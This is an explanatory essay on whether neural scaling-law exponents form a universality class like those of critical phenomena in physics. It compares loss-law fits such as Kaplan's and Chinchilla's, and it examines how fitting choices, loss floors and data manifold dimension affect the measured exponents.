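# Do neural scaling exponents form a universality class?

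## What universality means in physics and what it would mean for neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes on examples to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss is the cross-entropy of the next token, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers have found that the loss falls roughly as a power law as developers add parameters, training data or compute (the arithmetic done in training), so each doubling of a resource removes about the same fraction of the loss that can still be removed. These regularities are called neural scaling laws, and the power in the power law is the scaling exponent.

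Physicists have long known of similar power laws in materials close to certain phase transitions. Unexpectedly, materials with almost nothing in common can have the same exponents there, as carbon dioxide does with a magnet whose atoms can point only up or down. Physicists call a set of systems that share exponents in this way a universality class. Several researchers have asked whether neural networks form one too, and the word "universal" is now common in work on scaling laws, where it has more than one meaning.

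### Critical points and their exponents

Water and steam differ mainly in density. When they are heated together in a closed vessel, always at the boiling temperature for the pressure inside, the water becomes less dense and the steam denser. At about 218 atmospheres they reach water's critical point, where the two densities are equal and boiling no longer occurs. In his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, Wilson (1982) described drops of water and bubbles of steam mixing at this point at every size from the visible down to the atomic. Magnets also have a critical point, the Curie temperature. Below it, a ferromagnet stays magnetized without any outside field, but the magnetization shrinks as the magnet warms and reaches zero at the Curie temperature.

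The two cases match quantity for quantity. Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, set out the correspondence: the fluid's density, counted from its critical value, stands in for magnetization, and its compressibility for magnetic susceptibility, which is how strongly the magnetization responds to a small field. Write t = (T − T_c)/T_c for the relative distance from the critical temperature T_c. Close to t = 0,

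- the specific heat varies as |t|^−α,
- the magnetization, or the density difference, vanishes as |t|^β,
- the susceptibility, or the compressibility, grows as |t|^−γ,
- the correlation length, the distance over which fluctuations stay in step, grows as |t|^−ν.

The powers α, β, γ and ν are critical exponents. (The bare α belongs to specific heat. The scaling exponents of networks carry a subscript, such as α_N.)

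The standard model of such a system is the Ising model, a lattice of arrows that can point only up or down, in which neighbours have lower energy when they point the same way. If "up" means that a molecule occupies a site and "down" means that the site is empty, the same equations describe a gas. Although this is a very crude model of a gas, Pelissetto and Vicari state that it gives exact predictions for the critical exponents of real fluids, and the values in the table support this. Digits in brackets give the uncertainty in the last digits, and the last column comes from experiments on the liquid–vapour transition.

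| Exponent | Landau's theory | Calculated, three-dimensional Ising class | Measured, fluids |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 0.110(1) | 0.111(1) |
| β | 1/2 | 0.3265(3) | 0.327(2) |
| γ | 1 | 1.2372(5) | 1.233(10) |
| ν | 1/2 | 0.6301(4) | 0.62(3) |
| α + 2β + γ | 2 | 2.000 | 1.998 |

Calculations have since become much more precise. In *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) obtained ν = 0.62997097(12) from consistency conditions that any scale-invariant theory of this kind must meet. A completely different method, direct simulation of the arrows, gives 0.62998(5).

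Experimental values vary more than the table suggests. In the results that Pelissetto and Vicari collected, magnets with a single preferred axis have β between roughly 0.315 and 0.34, some with wide error bars. One liquid–vapour experiment gave 0.341(2), which is several error bars too high. They judge that the systems substantially agree, with small discrepancies.

Lev Landau's older theory, which assumed that only atomic-scale fluctuations matter, also predicts power laws, but with the wrong exponents. A power law alone therefore does not place a system in a universality class. Magnets can also belong to different classes. Those whose atomic moments can turn freely in a plane share their exponents with superfluids, and *Theories of Matter* (2010) assigns both to a different class from Ising magnets and boiling liquids. The number of spatial dimensions also matters. The specific heat of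 a two-dimensional Ising magnet, for example, diverges only logarithmically.

### Why different materials share exponents

Physicists explain universality with the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly removes fine detail from the description of a system and then rescales it. According to Kadanoff's *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011), Wilson put the theory together in 1971 from earlier ideas about scaling and universality.

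We can divide a magnet into blocks two atoms wide and replace each block with one arrow showing its overall direction, which removes the fine detail. We then shrink the picture until the blocks are as close together as the atoms were. The result is again a magnet, but with different interaction strengths. (Wilson's version achieves the same thing by averaging out fluctuations one band of wavelengths at a time, from the atomic scale upwards.) From most starting temperatures, repeating this process leads to either complete order or complete disorder. From exactly the critical temperature, it leads to a set of interaction strengths that further repetition doesn't change, called a fixed point. A system at a fixed point looks the same at every magnification, which is why drops and bubbles of all sizes appear together in water at its critical point.

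Small departures from the fixed point can be described as a set of independent deviations, each with its own number y. A step with blocks b atoms wide multiplies each deviation by b^y. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) defines a deviation as relevant if y is positive, so that it grows, and irrelevant if y is negative, so that it shrinks. For the three-dimensional Ising class, Pelissetto and Vicari give y values of about 1.588 for temperature, 2.482 for the magnetic field, and −0.84 for the slowest-shrinking irrelevant deviation. After ten doublings of the block size, a small temperature deviation has grown about 60,000-fold, while the irrelevant one has shrunk to 0.3% of its starting size. Most of what distinguishes carbon dioxide from a magnet, such as the shape of the molecules or the layout of the crystal, either shrinks in this way or only shifts the critical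 temperature. Both systems reach the same fixed point, and the universality class is the set of all systems that reach it.

The exponents then follow from the two positive numbers. Call them y_t for temperature and y_h for the field h, and let d be the number of dimensions. Near the critical point the part of the free energy that behaves irregularly obeys

f(t, h) = b^−d · f(b^y_t · t, b^y_h · h)

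for any block size b. Choose b so that b^y_t · |t| = 1, and f becomes |t|^(d/y_t) times a function of the single combination h/|t|^(y_h/y_t). The specific heat comes from differentiating f twice by temperature, the magnetization from differentiating once by the field, and the susceptibility from differentiating twice by the field. Reading off the powers of |t| gives

α = 2 − d/y_t, β = (d − y_h)/y_t, γ = (2y_h − d)/y_t.

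The terms in d, y_t and y_h cancel in the sum α + 2β + γ, so it equals 2. Physicists call this the Rushbrooke relation.

The bottom row of the table tests this relation. The calculated values add up to 2.000, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because theorists often derive α and β from relations of this sort. The measured fluid values are a more independent check. β and γ come from one publication and α from another, and the sum is 1.998, with an uncertainty of about 0.01. Landau's wrong exponents also add up to 2, so the relation supports the scaling argument but can't be used to tell which class a system belongs to.

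Unlike the exponents, the coefficients that multiply the power laws (physicists call them amplitudes) depend on the microscopic make-up of each material. Only certain combinations of coefficients are universal. For example, the ratio of the susceptibility's coefficient just above the critical temperature to its coefficient just below is about 4.75 throughout the Ising class.

Some of this is unproven. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022), a mathematical survey, says it is wide open whether the critical three-dimensional Ising model converges to the kind of theory that underlies calculations like those of Chang and colleagues. The case for universality in three dimensions consists of a physical argument and a great many numerical results that agree. It would be unreasonable to demand a theorem for neural networks before taking the idea seriously, but the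 numerical results would have to agree there too.

### The loss law and the price of an exponent

For networks the usual starting point is the formula

L = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data, in tokens or examples. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, use this form and credit earlier measurements by Hestness, Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues for it. E is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains with unlimited resources; no model can be certain of the next word in a novel. Everything above E is reducible loss. A and B are coefficients, and α_N and α_D are scaling exponents.

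If data is plentiful enough that only the term in N matters, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α_N) times as many parameters. That is 8 times as many for α_N = 1/3 and about 9,000 times as many for α_N = 0.076. Doubling the number of parameters removes 21% of the reducible loss in the first case and 5% in the second.

A better coefficient has a different kind of value. If someone finds a trick that halves A at α_N = 1/3, the trick is worth an eightfold saving in parameters for a small model and the same eightfold saving for a huge one. A trick that raises α_N is worth more the larger the model. (How precisely anyone can measure α_N is in dispute, partly because the fitted slope depends on the fitted floor E.)

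### Three claims that go by one name

People who call scaling exponents universal may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The *fixed-exponent claim* is that one set of exponents holds for a broad family of models, regardless of the details of their training data and network design. This is the closest counterpart to the Ising class. If it is true, altering the data or the design can change A, B and E but not the exponents.

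The *data-dependent claim* is that a few measurable properties of the data determine the exponents, and that most details of the model do not matter. Similarly, in physics the class depends on the dimension of space and the number of independent directions in which the arrows can point. Those are whole numbers, which keeps the classes separate. But a property of a dataset, such as how steeply the frequency of its patterns falls from common to rare, can take any value, so there might be a continuous range of classes, and in the worst case one for every dataset. The claim would still explain something if researchers could measure the property before training and predict the exponent from it, but not if they could only infer the property from the loss curve.

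Under the *shared-form claim*, neural networks share only the power-law form, and their exponents vary with many details of data, model and training. A physicist would not call this universality, since Landau's theory and the Ising model also share the power-law form but have different exponents.

The fixed-exponent and data-dependent claims are hard to separate in practice. If two groups train different language models on much the same web text and find the same exponents, the result fits both claims. To tell them apart, researchers have to deliberately change the data. To tell the data-dependent claim from the shared-form claim, they have to deliberately change the architecture or training method.

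### Four tests

Physics suggests the following tests for universality. Each has a strict version and an easier one, and published results often pass only the easier one.

**Universality means that exponents stay the same when details change.** In physics, the evidence for this includes ordinary fluids, mixtures of two liquids, soapy solutions and magnets. The equivalent test for neural networks is to change the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters), the architecture or the dataset, and see whether the exponent changes or only the coefficient. The changes have to be wide-ranging, because testing twenty sizes of one architecture on one dataset is more like measuring twenty samples of carbon dioxide than comparing a fluid with a magnet.

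**Relations among exponents.** The loss law already implies one. Compute grows roughly in proportion to N times D. In compute-optimal training, which splits a compute budget between model size and data so as to reach the lowest loss, the two reducible terms stay in a fixed proportion, as Qiu and colleagues show. It follows that the reducible loss falls with compute C as a power law with exponent

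α_C = α_N · α_D / (α_N + α_D).

If α_N and α_D are both 1/3, then α_C is 1/6, and halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. But this relation between the exponents holds for any values of α_N and α_D, just as the Rushbrooke relation holds for Landau's exponents. Confirming it therefore supports the additive form of the loss law and little else. A relation that tied α_N to α_D, or either of them to a measured property of the data, would be much better evidence of universality.

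Near a critical point, magnetization measurements at many temperatures and fields collapse onto a single curve for all members of a universality class, once the axes are rescaled by constants particular to each material. Qiu and colleagues found something that looks similar in neural networks. They trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on images and chess games, and simpler networks on an artificial task. For each run, they subtracted the estimated floor E from the loss, divided the result by its final value, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. Curves from different model sizes coincided. When the learning rate (the size of the training steps) decayed towards zero, the differences between sizes in the later part of training were smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the same model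 from different random starts. The collapse was sensitive to how the training data grew with model size. In the chess runs, the best choice was to increase the data as the 1.02 power of model size, and raising that power to 1.2 broke the collapse.

This is an impressive regularity, but the curves collapse across sizes within one task and one learning-rate schedule. For a constant learning rate Qiu and colleagues derive the common curve from the loss law. With x for the fraction of training completed and r = α_N/α_D, it is

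(r · x^−α_D + 1)/(r + 1).

The formula still contains the exponents, so a dataset with different exponents would have a different curve. All three claims are compatible with that, but a collapse that held across unrelated datasets would favour the fixed-exponent claim.

A claim of universality needs **an independent account of which details matter**. A physicist who knows the dimension of a new magnet, the directions its atomic moments can take and the range of its forces can usually name its class before anyone measures an exponent. Without such an account, universality is only a pattern in past results, and any exception can be explained away by declaring afterward that some detail was relevant. This is probably the hardest test for neural networks to meet, and the only one that would explain why different networks share an exponent.

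### Where the analogy is weak

To renormalize a magnet, physicists must separate fine details from coarse ones, which they do by physical distance. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) write in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* that the neural network field has no precise or agreed notion of scale in data or models, and does not know how coarse-graining (the removal of fine detail) should work. They construct a version of coarse-graining for a restricted set of weakly non-linear networks, and find a form of universality there when data is abundant.

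*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates for "scale" in a neural network, including the length of the text being considered, the amount of noise in an image generator, and the order of patterns in the network's activity from strong to weak. Different choices will usually lead to different renormalization flows. Nearness is also ambiguous. An atom acts mainly on its neighbours, but two pieces of information in a language model may be close because the words are side by side, are related in meaning, or are represented alike by the network. Greenspan and colleagues also regard width and dataset size as controls that select a regime, not as directions along which to coarse-grain. If they are right, the horizontal axes of scaling plots, N and D, are not the "scale" of renormalization theory.

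A magnet shows critical power laws when an experimenter brings it close to one particular temperature. Language models show power laws over a wide range of sizes without anyone tuning a comparable parameter. Treating unlimited resources as the critical point, with 1/N in place of t, doesn't supply a transformation with a fixed point, so it gives no reason for different models to share exponents. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also point out that word frequencies in natural language already follow a power law (Zipf's law), and a network's exponent might simply come from regularities of this sort in its data. The data-dependent claim could then be true even if renormalization doesn't explain the exponents.

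For now, the terms "relevant" and "irrelevant" are borrowed from physics, but they are still useful for describing experimental results. If switching optimizers changes the prefactor A but not the exponent α_N, the switch behaves like an irrelevant perturbation, whether or not there is a renormalization-group flow under which it shrinks.

### Prediction beyond tested scales

Developers choose the design of an expensive model largely by training cheaper ones and extrapolating from their results. How far they can trust the extrapolation depends on which claim is true.

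Under the fixed-exponent claim, small experiments need only determine the coefficients and the floor, and a recipe that has the lower loss at small scale also has it at large scale, as long as the floor is the same. Under the data-dependent claim, this still holds for changes in model design, but a new mixture of training data needs a new exponent, which could in principle be predicted from the data. Under the shared-form claim, the ranking of two recipes can reverse. Suppose recipe P has a reducible loss 20% below that of recipe Q at the largest size anyone has tested, but Q's exponent is larger by 0.05. Q matches P once the models are about 87 times larger and has the lower loss beyond that size, so a developer who compared them only at the tested size would pick the wrong recipe for those larger models.

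Even true universality would not remove all the risk of extrapolating, because measurements cover a finite range. They give an effective exponent, the slope over that range, which may differ from the slope at very large scale. This happened in physics with ionic fluids, which are liquids made of charged particles. Experiments seemed to show that some of them followed Landau's exponents, and for years physicists treated these fluids as an exception to the Ising class. Pelissetto and Vicari report a consensus that they do belong to the class, but that the Ising exponents can appear only in an extremely narrow range around the critical point. Outside that range, even careful measurements would show a clean power law that gives the wrong answer when extrapolated.

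## How exponents are measured and how far the fit can move them

A scaling exponent is one constant in a formula that researchers fit to the results of a few dozen or a few hundred training runs. Its value therefore depends on the formula, the choice of runs and the fitting method, as well as on the networks. These choices can change an exponent by a factor of two or more, which matters a great deal when judging whether two exponents are the same.

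### From training runs to a slope

Researchers begin with a grid of model sizes N and training-set sizes D. For each point on the grid, they choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates). Tuning large models takes a lot of compute, so researchers often tune small ones and extrapolate the best settings to the large ones. They then train every model, measure its loss on text it has not seen, and fit the loss law to the results.

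The most common fitting method comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the procedure. A program adjusts E, A, B, α_N and α_D to minimize the total penalty for gaps between the logarithms of the measured and predicted losses. The penalty grows with the square of the gap when the gap is small, but only linearly when it is large, so that a few bad runs cannot dominate. Because the search can get stuck, the program repeats it from 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result. The procedure doesn't show how close that result is to the true optimum, or whether very different constants would fit almost as well.

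The two most influential sets of values are far apart. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported α_N ≈ 0.076 and α_D ≈ 0.095, using formulas without a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models, reported α_N ≈ 0.339 and α_D ≈ 0.285, with a floor of 1.69. Both groups trained transformers to predict text, much of it from the web, so their exponents should have been much closer under the fixed-exponent claim, and probably under the data-dependent claim too.

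Hoffmann's values were partly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, dropped five outliers and fitted the same formula again. They obtained α_N = 0.348, α_D = 0.366 and E = 1.817, with standard errors of about 0.02 for the exponents and 0.03 for E. Hoffmann's program had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, so the search stopped too early. This also made the error bars so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's paper also rounded α_D from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

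The refit hardly changed α_N but raised α_D by more than a quarter. As a result, a theory that predicts α_N = α_D agrees with the corrected values but not with the published ones.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

The best-known disagreement between the two groups was about how to spend a compute budget C. If the best model size grows as C^a, the loss law gives a = α_D/(α_N + α_D). Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at 0.73, which favours very large models trained on relatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at about 0.5, which means model size and data should grow at the same rate. Developers normally lower the learning rate during training, and Hoffmann's group suspected that the estimates differed because Kaplan's group had not matched this decay to the length of each run.

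Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using more than 900 runs on two collections of web text. They first reproduced Kaplan's set-up and got *a* = 0.88, the value Kaplan had found before correcting for batch size. They then changed the set-up step by step.

| Step | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
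| Reproducing Kaplan's set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Kaplan's compute count left out the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This understated compute by about 10% for larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which is longer than the best training run for some small models. Kaplan's batches were also so large that small models received only a few hundred updates. The learning-rate decay that Hoffmann suspected changed a by only about 0.03, and the last row matches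 Hoffmann's value without any decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer mostly by calculation. Kaplan had also left out the embedding parameters, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers. This table makes up half of a model with 20 million parameters but a negligible share of a very large one, so leaving it out bends the curve. Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla loss law in terms of non-embedding parameters, generated artificial training curves for models of Kaplan's sizes, and obtained a value of *a* between 0.74 and 0.78.

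Pearce and Song did the same for α_C, the exponent with which loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan's value was 0.057, while the Chinchilla data give 0.155 or 0.178, depending on the fit. When they simulated Chinchilla-type models and analysed them in Kaplan's way, with non-embedding compute, small models and no loss floor, they got 0.066 to 0.069. Most of the threefold difference therefore came from counting and curve fitting, and hardly any of it requires a difference between the networks.

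But agreement on a is limited evidence that studies agree on α_N and α_D, because a depends only on their ratio and is 0.5 whenever the two are equal. After Porian and colleagues matched Hoffmann's a, their fitted α_C was about 0.1. If α_N and α_D are equal, α_C is half of either, so both would be near 0.2, compared with about 0.36 for the refitted Chinchilla data. Porian and colleagues used smaller models, different text and a constant learning rate, and any of these might explain the gap.

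Tuning affects the loss exponent too. In the same experiments, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets but hardly at all at large ones. Badly tuned small models make the loss appear to fall faster with scale than it does. By chance, this error almost exactly offset the undercounting of compute, so the loss curve from Kaplan's set-up nearly coincides with the fully corrected one.

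### The effect of irreducible loss

Kaplan's formulas had no floor, and the effect of leaving it out is easy to work out. Suppose that data is plentiful and L = E + A·N^−α. Differentiating with respect to ln N gives

dL/d ln N = −α·A·N^−α = −α(L − E),

and dividing by L gives the slope on a plot of log loss against log size:

d ln L/d ln N = −α(L − E)/L.

A straight line through the total loss therefore measures α(L − E)/L instead of α. With α = 0.35, E = 1.8 and L = 2.3, the measured exponent is 0.35 × 0.5/2.3 = 0.076, less than a quarter of the true exponent.

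That matches Kaplan's α_N, but these numbers only illustrate the size of the effect and do not explain Kaplan's value. The same formula gives an exponent of 0.16 at L = 3.3 and 0.035 at L = 2.0, and Kaplan's plots bend far less than that. Kaplan also used a different dataset and counted parameters differently.

Including a floor helps only if its value is right. Subtracting E′ when the true floor is E changes the measured slope from α to α(L − E)/(L − E′). In the example, a floor 0.1 too low gives a slope of 0.29, and one 0.1 too high gives 0.44. The floors in the original and corrected Chinchilla fits differ by 0.12.

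Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, experimented mainly on random walks and simplified language, but they also checked how omitting the floor changes the fit for real language models. They fitted a power law in N, with and without a floor, to the losses of six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens of the same dataset. Omitting the floor cut the exponent almost in half and made the mean squared error nearly ten times larger. The fit with a floor estimates three constants from only six points, so its exponent is uncertain, but it clearly describes the losses better than the fit without one.

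### Different exponents from the same runs

Under the loss law, α_D should be the same for every model size, because changing N only raises or lowers the whole curve. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this on the Chinchilla runs by fitting a separate curve in D for each model size, with its own floor, coefficient and exponent. The exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. With two extreme outliers excluded, the mean exponent was 0.41 and the standard deviation was 0.085. They also replaced the formula with a small neural network trained to predict loss from N and D, which nearly halved the error on held-out runs.

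| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | α_N | α_D | α_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, one curve per size | – | 0.3 to 0.6 | – |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, neural network | – | – | 0.16 |

The separate curves had about one-sixth of the mean squared error of the single formula, and Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that letting α_D vary with N is more accurate. They acknowledge that so many extra constants are bound to improve the fit. Some of the spread in α_D is probably noise, since each curve is fitted to a small share of 240 runs and any error in its floor affects its exponent. They also found that the fitted values changed with the range of data they included.

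Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, object to the loss law itself. It adds a term in N to a term in D, so it implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In two large grids of runs they found that the two interact, and that the usual law goes wrong mainly where a small model gets a great deal of data or a large model gets very little. They propose

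L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which is the usual law when k = 1. With plentiful data the reducible loss falls as N^−kα, so kα is the number to compare with α_N.

Videau and colleagues get α_N = 0.34 when they fit the usual law across their own grid of 134 runs, and 0.52 when they fit it only to the smallest models and the shortest runs. The new law gives an exponent of 0.73 × 0.31, or about 0.23. Its average error on three much larger runs was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the usual law, which is a good reason to take the lower exponent seriously. But they warn that k and E trade off against each other. The floor E drops from 1.75 to 1.14 under the new law, and none of their runs is large enough to distinguish a slowly falling term from a constant. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was closer to 1 and the new law predicted about as well as the usual one.

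For each of four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data, Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for constants that fit at least as well as the standard method's answer, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute budget. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. Part of this spread came from poor searching, since the standard method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better searching would not remove the problem, because two fits to artificial data still differed 75-fold when both were within 1% of the minimum. They report compute, not exponents, but curves of this form that agree over the measured range and then separate so widely must have different exponents or floors.

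### Drift over a finite range

Suppose now that the floor is known exactly and the runs have no noise. The measured slope can still be misleading if the reducible loss is a sum of two power laws, such as

x^−0.5 + x^−0.2,

where x is the model size divided by the size at which the two terms are equal. The effective exponent is the average of 0.5 and 0.2, weighted by the size of each term:

α_eff = (0.5·x^−0.5 + 0.2·x^−0.2)/(x^−0.5 + x^−0.2).

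| x | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α_eff | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

A laboratory with models between x = 0.1 and x = 10 would fit a power law with exponent 0.35, and the fit would stay within 3% of the true reducible loss over that range. If the reducible loss is 0.5 out of a total of 2.3, a 3% error is less than 0.7% of the total, which is smaller than the average error of the usual loss law inside Videau and colleagues' grids. The laboratory would have no reason to doubt the fit, yet a model 1,000 times larger than its largest would have twice the reducible loss that the fit predicts.

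Sums like this come up in ordinary practice, for example when a developer trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter. The loss is then a sum of two power laws in N, and unless α_N and α_D are equal, the slope drifts towards the smaller exponent as N grows.

Disagreement between exponents is therefore weak evidence against universality. Two laboratories could study this same kind of network, one near x = 0.01 and the other near x = 100, and report exponents of 0.44 and 0.26, although both would approach 0.2 with larger models. Agreement can be just as misleading. A network with an exponent of 0.35 at every scale would have the same exponent as this one near x = 1 but would improve faster at larger x.

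### What curve collapse can test

Qiu and colleagues found that the loss curves of models of different sizes coincide when rescaled. This collapse uses the whole course of training, which gives far more information than one final loss per model. Their transformers had three blocks of layers and widths from 768 to 2,048, and were trained on either CIFAR-5M, a set of about six million small computer-generated images, or records of chess games. Their simpler networks had seven layers and were trained to fit an artificial function with a power-law frequency spectrum.

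At a constant learning rate, the loss curves of models of different sizes differed about as much as repeated runs of one model. With a decaying rate, they differed less than repeated runs did, for up to the last half of training. The curves matched best when Qiu and colleagues subtracted the fitted floor, E, and matched poorly when they subtracted values far from it, so the method gives a rough check on E.

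Qiu and colleagues use the loss law itself to explain the result for a constant learning rate. The law's two reducible terms stay in proportion, so dividing by the final reducible loss cancels the model size. A decaying rate changes the shape of the curve because each update uses a random sample of the data, and the resulting noise raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to the current learning rate. They found that this noise, relative to the reducible loss, depends on the fraction of training completed and hardly at all on model size, so a schedule bends the curves of all sizes in almost the same way. With a single fitted constant, they could predict the image models' loss curves across schedules, sizes and training lengths.

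The extra tightness comes from dividing each run's loss by its final value. This cancels any random fluctuation that persists to the end of training and leaves only the noise added between a given moment and the end, which is very small when the learning rate is low.

Model size cancels out whatever the exponents are, so a collapse across model sizes is not evidence that different set-ups share exponents. With a constant learning rate, a set-up in which α_N and α_D are both 0.35 would collapse perfectly across model sizes, and so would one in which both are 0.2. But after a tenth of training, the common curve would be at 1.62 times its final value in the first set-up and 1.29 times in the second. Evidence of shared exponents would have to come from a collapse across set-ups, with the same schedule and reliable floors for both.

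Within a single set-up, the collapse determines the ratio α_N/α_D, which sets how fast the data should grow with model size. For the chess models the ratio is 1.02, which corresponds to a = 0.495, almost the same as Hoffmann's value for language. The chess models' loss could still fall with scale at a very different rate than the language models' loss.

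## Data manifold dimension as the source of the exponent

Anyone who claims that the exponent depends on the data must identify a measurable property of the data and explain why it should determine the exponent. One candidate is the data's intrinsic dimension. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but nearly all such lists look like static. Real photographs probably occupy only a thin, curved surface in the space of such lists, and far fewer than 3,072 coordinates are enough to locate a photograph on that surface. The surface is called a manifold, and the number of coordinates needed is its intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that d determines how quickly the loss falls as a network grows.

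### From cells to an exponent

Suppose a network has to learn a function f on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, which stands in for the data manifold. Data is unlimited, and the loss is squared error.

1. Divide the cube into cells of width s. There are s^−d of them. If each cell uses up a fixed number of parameters, N is proportional to s^−d, so s is proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. Within each cell, the network approximates f by a linear function. (Networks made of ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, always compute functions made of linear pieces.) A smooth curve departs from the best straight line by an amount proportional to the square of the line's length, so the error is proportional to s².
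3. The squared error is then proportional to s⁴, which is N^(−4/d).

This gives α_N ≈ 4/d, where one factor of 2 comes from the linear pieces and the other from squaring the error. The exponent would be 2/d with constant pieces and 2(k + 1)/d with pieces of polynomial degree k. Cross-entropy behaves like squared error here because its excess over the floor, the reducible loss, grows as the square of a small error in the predicted probabilities. The reducible loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d).

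The argument assumes that training finds a good solution, that the curvature of f is bounded, and that f depends on all d coordinates in a generic way. Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a lower bound on α_N, since a network can learn a simpler function faster. If f is the sum of a function of three coordinates and a function of six others, a network can fit the two separately, and the exponent should be 4/6, not 4/9.

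Roughness, by contrast, lowers the exponent. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) uses turbulence as an example. The difference in fluid velocity between two points grows only as the distance to the power h = 1/3, whereas h is 1 for a smooth function. The paper gives an exponent of 4h/d for such data. Even this may be too high, because linear pieces fit a curve with no well-defined slope no better than constant pieces do, and the exponent would then be 2h/d.

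If the theory is right, it explains why language models show power laws over a wide range of sizes without any tuning. Halving the cell width s takes 2^d times as many parameters, so when d is large, a wide range of N corresponds to a modest range of s. Architecture should affect the exponent only if it changes d.

### Four regimes

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data and distinguished four cases.

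| Regime | What grows | What stays fixed | Behaviour of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-limited | Data D | A small network | Approaches a plateau as 1/D |
| Variance-limited | Network width | A small dataset | Approaches a plateau as 1/width |
| Resolution-limited | Data D | A practically unlimited network | Falls as about D^(−4/d) |
| Resolution-limited | Parameters N | Practically unlimited data | Falls as about N^(−4/d) |

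The variance-limited exponent comes from random sampling. The loss on a finite training set differs from the true average loss by a random amount whose variance is proportional to 1/D. If the trained network responds smoothly to this difference, its test loss exceeds the value for unlimited data by an amount proportional to 1/D. A similar argument applies to very wide networks, whose random starting parameters matter less as width grows. (In deep networks N grows roughly as the square of the width, so an exponent of 1 in width is 1/2 in N.)

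Bahri and colleagues tested this by training networks of about 1,000 parameters on growing datasets and networks up to 11,585 units wide on 100 examples. The exponents stayed close to 1 across different datasets, architectures and loss functions.

The variance-limited exponent is a clear case of an exponent that stays the same when details change, but explaining it requires nothing like a renormalization-group fixed point, because the first term of almost any smooth expansion gives an exponent of 1. Landau's exponents are insensitive to detail for much the same reason. The variance-limited exponent also describes only the approach to a plateau whose height depends on the scarce resource. Large language models are not in this regime, since their data exponent is around 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla fit. Small models trained on a great deal of data might be, which could partly explain why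 the usual loss law fits them badly in Videau and colleagues' grids.

In the resolution-limited regime, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), and the reasoning about cells applies again. Bahri and colleagues prove only that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d), and they expect 4/d when the network provides an accurate piecewise-linear fit. (In very wide networks, d also controls how fast the spectrum of the data falls off, which is another route to the same exponent.)

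If α_N and α_D both equal 4/d, they equal each other, as they nearly do in the corrected Chinchilla fit. This supports the theory only mildly, because any account that treats parameters and data alike would predict the same equality.

The data manifold dimension d plays a role like that of spatial dimension in physics, except that researchers must estimate it for each dataset. Neighbouring values are hard to tell apart because going from d = 11 to d = 12 lowers the predicted exponent by only 0.03.

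### The original tests

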